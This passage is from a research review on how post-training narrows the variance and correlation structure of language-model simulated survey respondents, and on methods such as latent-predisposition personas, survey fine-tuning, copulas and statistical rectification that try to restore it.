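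The loss varied widely by country, with a ratio of 0.87 in Great Britain, 0.16 in Ethiopia and 0.11 in Nigeria. Nigeria's ratio is about a third of what the ideal predictor would keep, so the model failed to reproduce even differences that the personas described.

Supervised training on the same survey had a milder effect on Qwen 3.5 9B, whose spread fell from 0.73 to 0.68 while its accuracy rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. Reinforcement learning with a reward for exact matches changed almost nothing. Ziaei then rewarded each answer in proportion to how common it was among real respondents in that country, and the spread fell to 0.21. A reward for single answers can't teach a model to vary them, even when the reward is based on the whole human distribution. For example, if three answers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, they earn 1, 0.6 and 0.4 points, so a model gets the most points by always giving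 the first.

All these figures come from only six test questions, which the models answered in English for every country. Two of the questions also belong to the value dimensions that the personas describe. When Ziaei left those two out, the most accurate model still had the least spread of the models rechecked, apart from GPT-4o.

### Which stage costs the most depends on the training data

Studies of other model families disagree about which stage does the damage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through three training routes. They generated 16 responses to each prompt in 15 kinds of task, from summaries to stories to questions about values, and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The changes below are in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

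| Route | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | | 93% |

The Think and Instruct routes use the same sequence of methods but different data. The supervised data for Think consist of reasoning written by just two other language models, while the Instruct data come from more varied sources. Karouzos and colleagues therefore link the stage at which diversity disappears to the data and not to the method alone. However, the comparison is complicated because the Instruct model started from the supervised Think model, so it had already lost diversity and then regained some.

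When the Think models answered without their written reasoning, accuracy fell on the harder tasks but diversity did not recover, so the reasoning step itself was not suppressing diversity.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. On a set of programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that only 38% of the loss remained when they counted only correct solutions. Opinion questions have no correct answers to filter by, but part of a base model's spread on them may also come from misinterpreting the task.

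Other evidence suggests that preference tuning has a larger effect. According to the Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, models tuned toward human or synthetic preferences had less conceptual diversity than their base or instruction-tuned counterparts. One of its two tests was about the colours people associate with words. Adding unrelated, shuffled text to the prompt increased diversity more than personas did, though no model came close to human diversity.

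In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) used a simpler task. They told models to choose between options with given probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, and repeated the request 200 times. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the target. For OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, the average error was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after supervised tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Supervised tuning and DPO raised the error by about the same amount.

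Jang and colleagues compared two descendants of the same Qwen base model, which had an error of 0.203. One was trained further on large amounts of non-instruction text and had an error of 0.168, so more training is not harmful in itself. The other was instruction-tuned and had an error of 0.540. They also scaled the supervised update to OLMo 2's weights from 0% to 125% while keeping the prompt the same. The error rose from 0.236 to 0.410, which a difference in prompt format can't explain.

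Asking a model to choose at random differs from asking it to portray a population, and base models were not good at choosing at random either. But the test measures variation between repeated calls, which Ziaei's stage comparison leaves out. Together, the studies make it likely that both kinds of tuning reduce variation, by amounts that depend on what the developers trained on.

### Describing opinions and sampling them

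Tuned models can often state a distribution that they don't reproduce in their answers. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose one option with 70% probability and another with 30%, it chose the first in all 200 calls. Across five such tasks, its average error was 0.03 when it was asked to write out the distribution and 0.52 when it was asked to choose repeatedly.

A similar gap appeared on 100 opinion questions from Pew surveys. One hundred demographic personas answered each question, and their pooled answers had an error of 0.46 against the real ones. Asking the model once for the whole population's distribution, without personas, gave an error of 0.22. The personas' answers also varied little. In a smaller test with 50 calls for each pair of persona and question, 57% of the pairs produced the same answer every time.

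Raising the temperature can't easily undo this concentration on one answer. Sampling divides the difference in log-probability between two answers by the temperature. On some of the artificial tasks, GPT-4o's top two answers differed by 14, while a 70/30 split requires a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Reaching that split would require a temperature of 14 / 0.85, or about 17, and OpenAI's limit is 2.

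A description may be the better choice for researchers who need only the marginal distribution of each question. But it contains no respondents, so it doesn't show how answers to different questions are related. Asking for a joint distribution soon becomes impractical, because ten questions with five options each have nearly ten million combinations of answers.

Researchers could also ask the model for a distribution of answers for each persona and draw one answer from it. When Ziaei tried this with GPT-4o, the spread rose from 0.61 to 1.34 times the human value. On the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, the spread was twice the human value. Even if the distributions were perfect, drawing each answer separately would leave no covariance between answers among people who share a persona.

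The distinction also affects how to read *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark whose results seem partly to vindicate tuning. *SimBench* collected 20 datasets of human answers and choices and scored how well 45 language models predicted the distribution of responses to each question. A perfect prediction scores 100, and giving every option the same probability scores 0. The study included both a base and a tuned version of 13 models.

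Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree and lowered them on the most divisive ones. The gain became a loss at about 0.8 on a 0-to-1 scale of disagreement (normalised entropy), which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question. Across levels of disagreement, the gain from tuning correlated at −0.94 with the amount of disagreement. Hu and colleagues attribute this pattern to two opposing effects. Tuning directly improved scores by an estimated 6.5 points, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, but lowered them by 1.7 points by making the predictions less varied.

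However, they read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer options and asked the tuned models to state percentages. They chose the method that suited each type best, which is fair for a benchmark of prediction. The gains on consensus questions therefore apply to tuned models when they describe a population. A simulated sample requires single answers from many personas, and the results from Jang and colleagues suggest that tuned models would score worse when answering this way.

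### Views that tuned models avoid

Tuning also changes which answers a model gives. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared base and tuned versions of six models from Google, Meta and Mistral AI. Each prompt described a persona by one trait, such as being a Republican, and specified whether the persona liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group. The model then had to express the persona's opinion of that group.

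Given identical prompts, the tuned models added moral commentary to about 40% of their responses, compared with about 1% for the base models. The tuned models spoke as an AI assistant in two thirds of cases. Telling them not to reduced this to about a quarter, but refusals became more common. A third of the prompts specified dislike, and about a third of the base models' responses were negative, but only 9% of the tuned models' responses were.

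In a second experiment, Lyman and colleagues asked models to adopt 1,322 personas, based on real survey respondents, and list four words that describe Democrats and four that describe Republicans. They excluded one model that could not do the task. Tuned models followed the instructions better than base models. It was also easier to identify a persona's own party from the tuned models' words, and for all but one model this brought the results closer to the human rate. But the tuned models' words were too positive and less extreme than people's, while the base models' words were too negative. People and base models both described Republicans more negatively than Democrats, but this difference mostly disappeared in the tuned models.

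Lyman and colleagues measured content and tone, not spread or covariance, but a model that avoids negative answers could also change correlations. Partisans who like their own party often dislike the other one, so ratings of the two parties tend to be negatively correlated. A model that replaces strong dislike with mild approval weakens that correlation. Refusals can also weaken it, because the personas with the most hostile views are the most likely to drop out of the data.

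The most extreme case in Ziaei's study is a question about whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The version of Tulu 3 with survey training answered 1 for all 1,544 personas. Real Kenyans averaged 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95. GPT-4o's answers did not vary either. Researchers would have to drop the question from an invariance test, as Sühr and colleagues did with the personality items on which GPT-4's answers were constant.

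### Correlations before and after preference tuning

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, come closest to measuring what preference tuning does to covariance. They simulated the answers of 277 professional philosophers to 100 philosophical questions. Each persona listed the philosopher's university, doctorate, and areas of specialisation and interest. The models answered one question at a time at temperature 0, so all the covariance in their answers comes from differences between personas.

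The variance of the philosophers' answers to a typical question was 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers. The models also relied heavily on specialisation. In GPT-5.1's answers, specialising in the philosophy of biology correlated at 0.93 with the view that personal identity is biological. The strongest correlation between any background detail and any position was 0.57 among the 277 philosophers and 0.29 in a survey of 1,785.

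Shi and Haupt then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on 3,434 real answers by philosophers. The preferred response was the philosopher's actual position, and the rejected one was its opposite ("accept" instead of "reject", for example). They compared the results before and after:

| | People | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average variance of a question | 0.062 | 0.042 | 0.028 |
| Variance in the six largest components | 22.4% | 30.0% | 33.5% |
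| Difference from the human range of correlations | 0 | 0.155 | 0.062 |
| Match with the human correlations, pair by pair | 1 | 0.064 | 0.083 |

Shi and Haupt conclude that DPO improved the correlation structure but reduced diversity. The loss of diversity is clear, since the variance fell by a third and every persona gave the same answer on each of 15 questions. The evidence for a better correlation structure is mainly the third row, which compares how many correlations are weak, moderate or strong, regardless of which questions they connect. The last row measures whether the right questions correlate, and it barely changed. The share of variance in the largest components moved further from the human figure.

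The human correlations are also very uncertain. On average, each philosopher answered only 19 of the 100 questions. If those answers were spread evenly, about ten people would have answered both questions in a typical pair, and the standard error of their correlation would be around 0.3. Even a perfect simulation would then match the human correlations poorly, and Shi and Haupt give no human baseline to show how poorly. Chance also makes the human correlations look more extreme than they are, so simulated correlations could resemble them more just by becoming noisier.

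This experiment also differs from ordinary preference tuning. Shi and Haupt use "base" to mean only that the model had not yet gone through their own DPO run. They took their preferences from philosophers' survey answers, whereas developers of chat models use judgments about helpful responses. The results therefore describe one kind of additional training, not the step from a base model to a chat model.

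### How to separate the effects of the stages

Most of these studies measure spread or the variety of text, and none fits a factor model to the same language model at each stage of training. A loss of spread does not prove that correlations or loadings have changed. This gap exists more widely in research on simulated respondents. Kumagae and Kaneko point out that even the team that built the interview-based twins scored each question separately and left correlations across the sample to later work.

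Researchers could close the gap with models that are already public. Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 all come with a checkpoint for each training stage. Researchers would run the same political questionnaire on every checkpoint with the same personas, using at least four items for each latent trait. They would put the whole questionnaire into one conversation, sample at a temperature of 1, and repeat it several times for each persona to separate variation between personas from variation within them.

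With R runs per persona, the covariance of the personas' average answers still contains some of the covariance within personas:

$$\operatorname{cov}(\bar X,\bar Y)=\operatorname{cov}(\operatorname{E}[X\mid B],\operatorname{E}[Y\mid B])+\frac{1}{R}\operatorname{E}[\operatorname{cov}(X,Y\mid B)]$$

With ten runs, a tenth of it remains, and researchers can estimate that part from the repeated answers and subtract it. They would then test invariance between real and simulated members of each party at each stage. Different effects of tuning would leave different traces:

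| If tuning... | the next checkpoint should show... |
|---|---|
| shrinks all answers toward the item means | smaller variances, with the same correlations and loadings |
| makes each persona repeat its most likely answer | less covariance within personas, and often more between them |
| favours socially acceptable answers | shifted intercepts or thresholds on sensitive items |

Prompts complicate comparisons between base and tuned models, because base models continue a text while tuned models respond to a request. Using both an unfinished interview and a direct instruction at every training stage would show how much the format matters. Jang and colleagues avoided the problem by adding the tuning update in fractions, which changes only the weights.

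Each released checkpoint also builds on the earlier training stages, so if correlations change after DPO, the cause might be DPO itself or its combination with the supervised tuning before it. To tell these apart, researchers would have to train extra versions, some with DPO applied directly to the base model and others with supervised tuning on broader or narrower data. For a baseline, they would compare one half of the human sample with the other, using the same test they apply to each checkpoint.

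## Attempts to restore the missing structure

Researchers have tried to repair simulated samples by making personas more individual, training models on survey answers, and correcting the output with human data. Most of these repairs use information about real people, so a fair test compares them with ordinary statistical methods that use the same information.

The obvious alternative to a language model is a Gaussian copula, which roughly tied with the best language model in the Lithuanian audit. To build one, a researcher replaces each person's answer to each question with a position on a normal curve, estimates how these positions correlate between questions, draws new sets of positions with the same correlations, and turns them back into answers. A copula can only be fitted to existing answers, so a language model is most useful for new questions and for groups that no survey has covered.

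### A public of loyal partisans

Geonwoo Bang, Dongho Kim and Moohong Min, in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, began by measuring what was wrong with ordinary personas. They described real respondents to three language models by age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Their main survey asked 622 Americans 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and asked most of them again ten days later. They also used the General Social Survey and a survey on federal spending, though GPT-6.1 Sol took only the main survey. The figures below are ratios to the human value, so 1 is ideal:

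| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.6 to 2.4 | 2.0 to 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Gap between the parties | 1.4 to 1.8 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Spread within parties | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.56 to 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Variance explained by party | 2.5 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 4.3 | 7.6 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme on every measure, even though it answered the whole questionnaire in one call. For the two open models, the probabilities of the answer options were read separately for each question. A single call therefore makes covariance within a group possible but doesn't ensure a realistic amount of it.

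Random error in the human answers does not explain Qwen's ratios, which are the lowest, because Qwen's personas were less reliable than people. After Bang and colleagues matched each question's overall distribution to the human one on the main survey, Qwen's correlations between unrelated issues were still 1.54 times the human level, while its reliability was 0.62 of the human level. Correcting both the human and Qwen correlations for random error would raise the ratio to about 1.54 / 0.62, or 2.5.

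### Noise can pass for disagreement

Common remedies for rigid personas include raising the temperature, telling the model that real people often hold mixed views, and adding a first-person life story. On Qwen, all of them lowered the correlations, but mainly by making each persona answer more randomly.

In the earlier example of noisy survey answers, people's underlying opinions correlated at 0.33 but their answers at only 0.20. Personas whose expected answers correlate at 0.60 will also give answers that correlate at 0.20 if their reliability falls to 0.33. The two groups look the same in a single survey, but asking the questions again will reveal the difference, because the personas will change their answers much more often than people do.

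Bang and colleagues found this pattern on the main survey. With the settings chosen for each remedy, reliability on Qwen was between 33% and 59% of the human level. Between two draws from the same persona, 14.9% to 18.1% of answers crossed the scale's midpoint, compared with 8.1% of people's answers over ten days.

They then sharpened the probabilities until the personas were about as consistent as people, and the gains disappeared. The correlation error, a distance between human and simulated correlations much like Libovický's, rose from 1.46–1.87 with the remedies alone to 2.24–2.54 after sharpening. The error between two human samples was 1.10.

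The noise explanation fits Gemma less well. Most of its personas were already nearly as consistent as people, and adjusting the temperature hardly changed that. Telling Gemma to expect mixed views lowered its correlation error from 2.64 to 2.20, which is still twice the human baseline. Reliability fell only slightly, so the instruction did more than add noise.

### Giving each persona stable departures from its party

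The proposed alternative, Latent-Predisposition Personas, gives each persona fixed peculiarities in place of random ones. It has four steps.

First, a program draws extra traits for each persona without looking at the person's survey answers. It assigns high, middle or low political engagement with probabilities of 25%, 35% and 40%, and rates each of six values, such as tradition and security, as not very, somewhat or very important. It also draws a number from a normal distribution for each issue, which determines how far the persona departs from others with the same general politics. Following Converse's idea that engaged citizens have more consistent opinions, less engaged personas depart more often:

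| Engagement | About the same | Somewhat different | Noticeably different |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Middle | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| Low | 19% | 34% | 47% |

The prompt states these departures in words. It might describe a strong Democrat as noticeably more conservative than like-minded people on taxes but noticeably more liberal on regulating banks.

Second, the researchers read the model's probability for each answer option. Third, they sharpen these probabilities by raising them to the power 1/0.15, so a 60/40 split becomes about 94/6. Preference tuning harms a simulated population through the same sharpening. It does less damage here because the personas now differ from one another, so the sample's variety doesn't depend on random answers.

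Fourth, they adjust the answers to match human totals for each question, either for the whole sample or separately for Democrats, independents and Republicans. The adjustment moves probability between neighbouring options while keeping the personas in the same order.

Bang and colleagues compared the methods at equal reliability, 0.9 of the human level, so that no method could gain from random answers. The correlation errors, after matching the totals within each party, were:

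| Survey and model | Best other persona | Latent predispositions | Two human samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main survey, Qwen | 2.15 | 1.65 | 1.10 |
| Main survey, Gemma | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.10 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 1.36 | 1.11 | 0.72 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Federal spending, Qwen | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Federal spending, Gemma | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The new personas do best in all six cases and close between 18% and 66% of the gap to the human baseline. Their advantage is least certain in the last row, where they had the lowest error in only 76% of the resampled comparisons. The method's settings were chosen using half of the main survey and kept for the other two surveys, with only the names of the issues changed.

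Most of the gain comes from the issue departures. Removing them raised the error on the main survey from 1.68 to 1.85 for Qwen and from 1.84 to 2.36 for Gemma. Replacing all the new traits with hobbies and daily routines raised Qwen's error to 2.10, so a longer prompt doesn't account for the improvement.

However, the program draws each issue's departure from the party line separately. Real Democrats who are conservative for their party on taxes are probably also somewhat more conservative on financial regulation. In the simulation, these departures are related only through the persona's level of engagement, which affects their size but not their direction. Engagement is also unrelated to the persona's age or education. The method therefore works largely by diluting the party line, as noise does, except that a persona's departures stay the same when it answers again.

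A second measure, energy distance, compares whole sets of answers within each party and is about zero between two human samples. For Qwen on the General Social Survey, after calibration, the distance from human answers was 0.022 for answers drawn independently from each party's human totals, 0.017 for demographic personas and 0.013 for the new personas. Even the best personas scored closer to the independent draws than to a second human sample.

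Independent draws are a weak baseline because they have no covariance within a party. A stronger baseline applied the same random departures directly to the demographic personas' probabilities, without mentioning them in the prompt. On Qwen, its error was 1.74, nearly as good as the 1.65 achieved by including the departures in the prompt. On Gemma, its error was 2.46, compared with 1.70 for prompting, so the model's own interpretation of the departures did reduce the error there.

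They did not test a copula. One fitted to individual answers from the other half of the survey should come close to the human baseline on correlation error, because it would copy a human correlation matrix. The new personas can still be useful when a researcher has only the published tables, which don't show which answers came from the same person.

For GPT-6.1 Sol, the new personas reduced error from 3.91 to 2.47 when the researchers matched only overall totals. When they matched totals within parties, the new personas had a higher error than the simple instruction about mixed views (2.22 compared with 1.91). The model applied each departure to every question on an issue, so correlations between answers on the same issue rose to about twice the human level.

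### Asking people about themselves

Researchers can collect a persona's peculiarities from real people instead of inventing them. Joon Sung Park and colleagues did this for the digital twins they built from two-hour interviews. *Matching-LLM* (Jiang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites the 2026 version of their paper, *AI simulations grounded in rich self-reports increase accuracy and reduce distortion*, as evidence that agents based on interviews and survey self-reports predict unseen answers better than agents given only demographics.

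In theory, interviews should help with structure too. Asking demographic personas each question in a separate call removes all covariance between answers among people who share a profile. An interview can restore some of it by adding details to the prompt that distinguish these people. If someone explains at length why they distrust institutions, a model can use that when answering questions about both vaccines and banks.

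Accuracy on individual answers doesn't show that the structure has been restored. In the earlier study of personality networks, richer information improved predictions of people's answers but never produced metric invariance. Researchers also have to interview people from the population being simulated, so interview-based agents save less fieldwork than demographic personas do. A researcher who already has many of a person's survey answers could predict the rest with a regression or a copula, so interview-based agents should outperform those methods.

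### Does survey training restore variation?

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that ordinary supervised training on survey answers brings a model's variation to the human level. This seems to conflict with Ziaei's finding that training on survey answers reduced variation.

Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two answers drawn for the same prompt are identical. If p(a) is the probability of answer a, then

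$$C(p)=\sum_a p(a)^2$$

If people split 60/40 between two answers, the collision probability (the chance that two randomly drawn answers match) is 0.52. A model that gives the same two answers 95% and 5% of the time has a collision probability of 0.905, which is 1.74 times the human value. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much.

Skobelev and colleagues trained four small instruction-tuned models on answers from the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked one question. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

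Smaller training sets sometimes worsened the results. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the General Social Survey started at 0.99, rose to 2.22 early in training, and then recovered.

Collision probability ignores which answer is popular, so a 40/60 split scores the same as a 60/40 split. The researchers therefore also checked the distributions themselves. The typical share of answers in the wrong option fell from between 32% and 76% to between 6% and 11%. They also proved that

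$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

where p is the human distribution and q is the model's. Supervised training reduces the KL divergence on the right when it succeeds, so the difference in variation has to shrink as the model approaches the human distribution.

Several differences in design help explain the disagreement with Ziaei:

- **The test questions.** Skobelev and colleagues tested the models on the questions and groups they had trained on. Ziaei tested them on six questions left out of training.
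- **The way of answering.** Skobelev and colleagues used the model's full probabilities, while Ziaei mostly took the single most likely answer. A perfectly trained model would always give the majority answer under that rule. This can't be the whole explanation, because two of Ziaei's survey-trained models hardly varied when sampled either.
- **The training objective.** Ziaei's largest model learned through DPO to prefer a person's own answer to another respondent's, which has a different optimum from supervised training.

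The last difference matters even with unlimited data. Let P(a) be the share of people with a given persona who choose answer a, and Q(a) the share among the other respondents. A person with this persona then prefers a to b with odds of P(a)Q(b) to P(b)Q(a). Putting these odds into the formula for preference tuning gives

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_{ref}(a)\left(\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This equals the human distribution P if the starting model already has the distribution Q and β is 1, but not in general. With a small β, training greatly exaggerates whatever distinguishes the persona from other respondents. Ziaei's supervised run, which doesn't have this problem, lost much less variation.

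Neither study shows that survey training restores covariance. Even if a model learned every group's distribution for every question perfectly, drawing each answer separately would give the same result as Kumagae and Kaneko's independent generator, which left more people without a close simulated counterpart than a copula did. On the questions and groups it was trained on, the model can at best match a table of human answers that the researcher already has.

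### Training on a few dozen people

A pilot study is a more realistic source of training data, since researchers often run one anyway. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) used a security game in which 929 Americans played attackers. They estimated where a defender had placed new security measures, then decided whether and where to attack.

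Without training, GPT-4.1 produced only 19 different combinations of beliefs across the 929 simulated participants, compared with 340 among people. After training on about 30 people from one of the game's eight conditions, it produced 244 or 374, depending on how the researchers chose the people. Training also made the model's attacks more consistent with its beliefs. People attacked the target they thought most likely to be protected in 24.7% of the relevant cases, while the untrained model did so almost every time. After training on a quarter of the participants from all eight conditions, the model did so in about 24% of cases.

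Versions with more varied answers did not necessarily reproduce the relationships in the human data, where 13 of 22 regression coefficients were statistically significant. The version with 374 combinations had the most varied answers but reproduced none of the 13 with the right sign and significance. The best version reproduced ten, but a third of the nine coefficients that were not significant in the human data were significant in its answers. A second human sample wouldn't reproduce all 13 either, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how many it would reproduce. They also did not compare the trained models with regressions run directly on the answers of the people used for training.

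Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested prompts, training and statistical correction on the same pilot sample. Their survey asked 1,466 South Koreans in May 2020 to judge the accuracy of 36 true and false claims about COVID-19. They used 74 people as the pilot and simulated the other 1,392. For each person they computed discernment, the average rating of the true claims minus that of the false ones, and checked three things:

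- Structural fidelity is whether 12 personal characteristics correlate with discernment as they do among people. A score of 1 means that the correlations agree in both sign and size.
- Marginal fidelity is how far the distribution of discernment is from the human one, so lower is better.
- Individual fidelity is the correlation between simulated and real discernment, person by person.

| Method | Structural | Marginal distance | Individual |
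|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, all claims in one call | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Persona, one claim per call | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Five pilot respondents added, one claim per call | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Trained to write the answer | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Trained with an added classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The trained models used the same pilot sample and Qwen3-8B model, but one had an added layer that chose among the answer options. That model clearly did best on the marginal measure. On the other two measures, its confidence intervals overlap those of an untrained persona answering one claim at a time. The rankings also come from only one pilot sample and one training run per method.

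"Structural" here refers only to how personal characteristics relate to one outcome, whereas in a factor analysis it refers to how answers to different questions vary together. Separate calls can therefore score well even though they remove all covariance between answers among people with the same profile.

The pilot data alone might have scored nearly as well as the language models. A correlation estimated from 74 people has a standard error of about 0.12. The pilot's correlations should therefore score about 0.60 on the structural measure if the 12 true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 0.86 if the standard deviation is 0.2. Choi and colleagues did not report this comparison, so it isn't clear that the trained model added any information about these relationships beyond the 74 people's answers.

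The best model's structural score was 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives. The confidence interval for conservatives is wide, from 0.00 to 0.65, because there were only 215 of them, but the difference is a reason to check groups separately.

### Why matching the totals isn't enough

A simpler correction uses published survey tables. If 70% of Republicans oppose a tax but only 50% of simulated Republicans do, a researcher can change the simulated answers until the percentages match. This corrects the marginal distribution for each question, but it can't create covariance between questions within a party.

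Suppose that simulated Republicans' answers to X and Y are unrelated. A correction replaces X with f(X) and Y with g(Y), where each rule looks at only one question. Knowing f(X) still tells us nothing about g(Y), so

$$\operatorname{cov}(f(X),g(Y)\mid G)=0$$

Adding random changes separately for each question doesn't restore the missing structure. Excess correlation is also hard to remove. A correction that keeps everyone in the same order on each question, as a strictly increasing rule does, leaves rank correlations unchanged. When Bang and colleagues matched Gemma's overall totals on the main survey, its correlations between unrelated issues were still 2.43 times the human level.

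Statistical rectification uses individual human answers, but usually to correct only one estimate at a time. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, combined simulated answers for a large sample of N people with real answers from n others:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda\hat y_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\lambda\hat y_j)$$

Here y is a person's real answer, ŷ is the model's answer for that person, and λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. Suppose the real answers of 100 people average 3.2, while the model's answers average 2.6 for those people and 2.7 for everyone else. With λ = 0.3, the estimate is 0.3 × 2.7 + 3.2 − 0.3 × 2.6, or 3.23. If the model is useless, λ should be zero, which leaves the average of the real answers.

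Without correction, the average error of the simulation methods across three survey questions was between 35% and 86%. With 100 human answers and a well-chosen λ, it was between 3% and 5%. Most of this improvement came from the human answers. The average λ was between 0.05 and 0.3, and the simulated answers added about as much precision as 1 to 14 extra respondents would have.

The gain is small because the model's answers correlate only weakly with people's. Under the formula, if N is very large and the correlation is r, the best λ increases the effective sample size by a fraction of r² / (1 − r²). The correlation of 0.28 that Suchecki and Florès found for Gemini would add about 9%. Their regression on the same personal details explained 19% of the variance in people's answers, which would add about 24%, but it needed thousands of people's answers as training data.

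Krsteski and colleagues stress that the simulated answers themselves stay biased, so a researcher can't use them afterwards to study correlations. The same formula could correct a covariance if y were the product of a person's deviations from the mean on two questions, but this would require human answers to both questions and a separate correction for each pair and each group. In Krsteski and colleagues' dietary survey, a correction for the whole sample reduced the error for six of the seven groups shown but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

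### Borrowing answers from an earlier survey

Jiang and colleagues matched each American and Chinese respondent in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey to a demographically similar person from the sixth. They then blended that person's old answer H with GPT-4o's simulated answer L:

$$M=hH+(1-h)L$$

The weight h was 0.23 for the United States and 0.31 for China. The old answers bring in covariance, which published totals do not, because all the old answers in a row come from one real person.

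GPT-4o's answers alone varied so little that the researchers could compute only 19 of 30 correlations for the United States and 27 of 30 for China. After blending these answers with old human answers, they could compute all 30 in both countries. However, blended answers can match a human correlation and still vary too little. GPT-4o gave every simulated American the same answer about theft and the same answer about bribery, so the blended answers to these two questions have exactly the same correlation as the old human answers but only 23% of their standard deviation.

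The old answers alone provide a simple baseline for the blend. In the United States, the average error in the correlations was 0.178 with the old answers alone and 0.141 with the blend, so GPT-4o seems to have improved the estimates. In China, the errors were 0.084 and 0.085. The researchers also tried the blend on six questions they had not used to choose h. It was closer to the human average than GPT-4o alone in 11 of 12 comparisons, but in China the old answers alone were closer than the blend on all six questions. The method needs answers from an earlier survey, which all of these questions had, so it can't help with a new question.

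### Questions nobody has asked yet

Neither the copula nor the matched survey can be used for new questions, so language models have their best chance there. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,229 questions from Pew surveys to predict how answers were distributed within each of 22 American groups. They then tested the models on different questions, including 133 from the General Social Survey. They measured error by how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the human distribution. For Llama-3-70B on the General Social Survey questions, the error was 0.160 with the best prompt and 0.096 after training. Assigning equal probability to every option gave an error of 0.208, and two human samples differed by 0.033. They report that the improvement extends to groups left out of training.

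The same kind of training was less successful in an outside test. Krsteski and colleagues applied it to models that answered two later Pew questions, and the average answers were off by 45% on living standards and 33% on the Supreme Court. These models had to give individual answers, and tuned models tend to do worse at that than at stating a distribution.

Latent predispositions transfer to new questions only in part. When Bang and colleagues stated departures for three issues and left out veterans' care and taxes, Qwen's correlations involving the omitted issues were 1.53 times the human level, about the same as with demographic personas. A researcher must therefore name every issue in advance. Older totals are good enough for calibration. With figures from the 2022 General Social Survey instead of the 2024 survey, the method still had the lowest error at human-level reliability on both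 open models.

Suh and colleagues' method predicts the distribution of answers to one question at a time, so it doesn't estimate how answers to different questions correlate. A researcher could try to get these correlations from a language model too. Ma and Powell found that GPT-4o identified fairly well which attitudes go together but made the correlations far too strong. The researcher could use questions with human answers to estimate how much to shrink the model's correlations, then use a copula to combine the shrunken correlations with the predicted distributions and generate respondents. The researcher would have to estimate the correlations separately within each party to avoid confusing them with differences between parties.

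Researchers could test this idea using only existing surveys by hiding some of the questions, predicting their distributions and correlations, and comparing the predictions with the real answers. The method should at least be more accurate than assuming that a new question correlates with the others about as strongly as the existing questions correlate with each other on average.

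## What structural tests add to the evaluation of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the aim that AI systems represent or serve people with differing values instead of one averaged view. How much response structure matters to it depends on the kind of pluralism a developer wants. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three:

- Overton pluralism means presenting the full range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable.
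- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a given perspective, such as a moral theory or the views of a group.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Evaluating Overton pluralism on a single question doesn't require covariance, because a list of views doesn't show how many people hold each one or what else they think. Structure matters when a question has several parts, such as what people think about taxes and immigration together. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, suggest measuring a list's coverage (the share of people's views that appear in it) and validity (the share of its views that people hold). Suppose people hold all four combinations of two opinions, but the model lists only the two that follow party lines. The list then has perfect validity but only 50% coverage.

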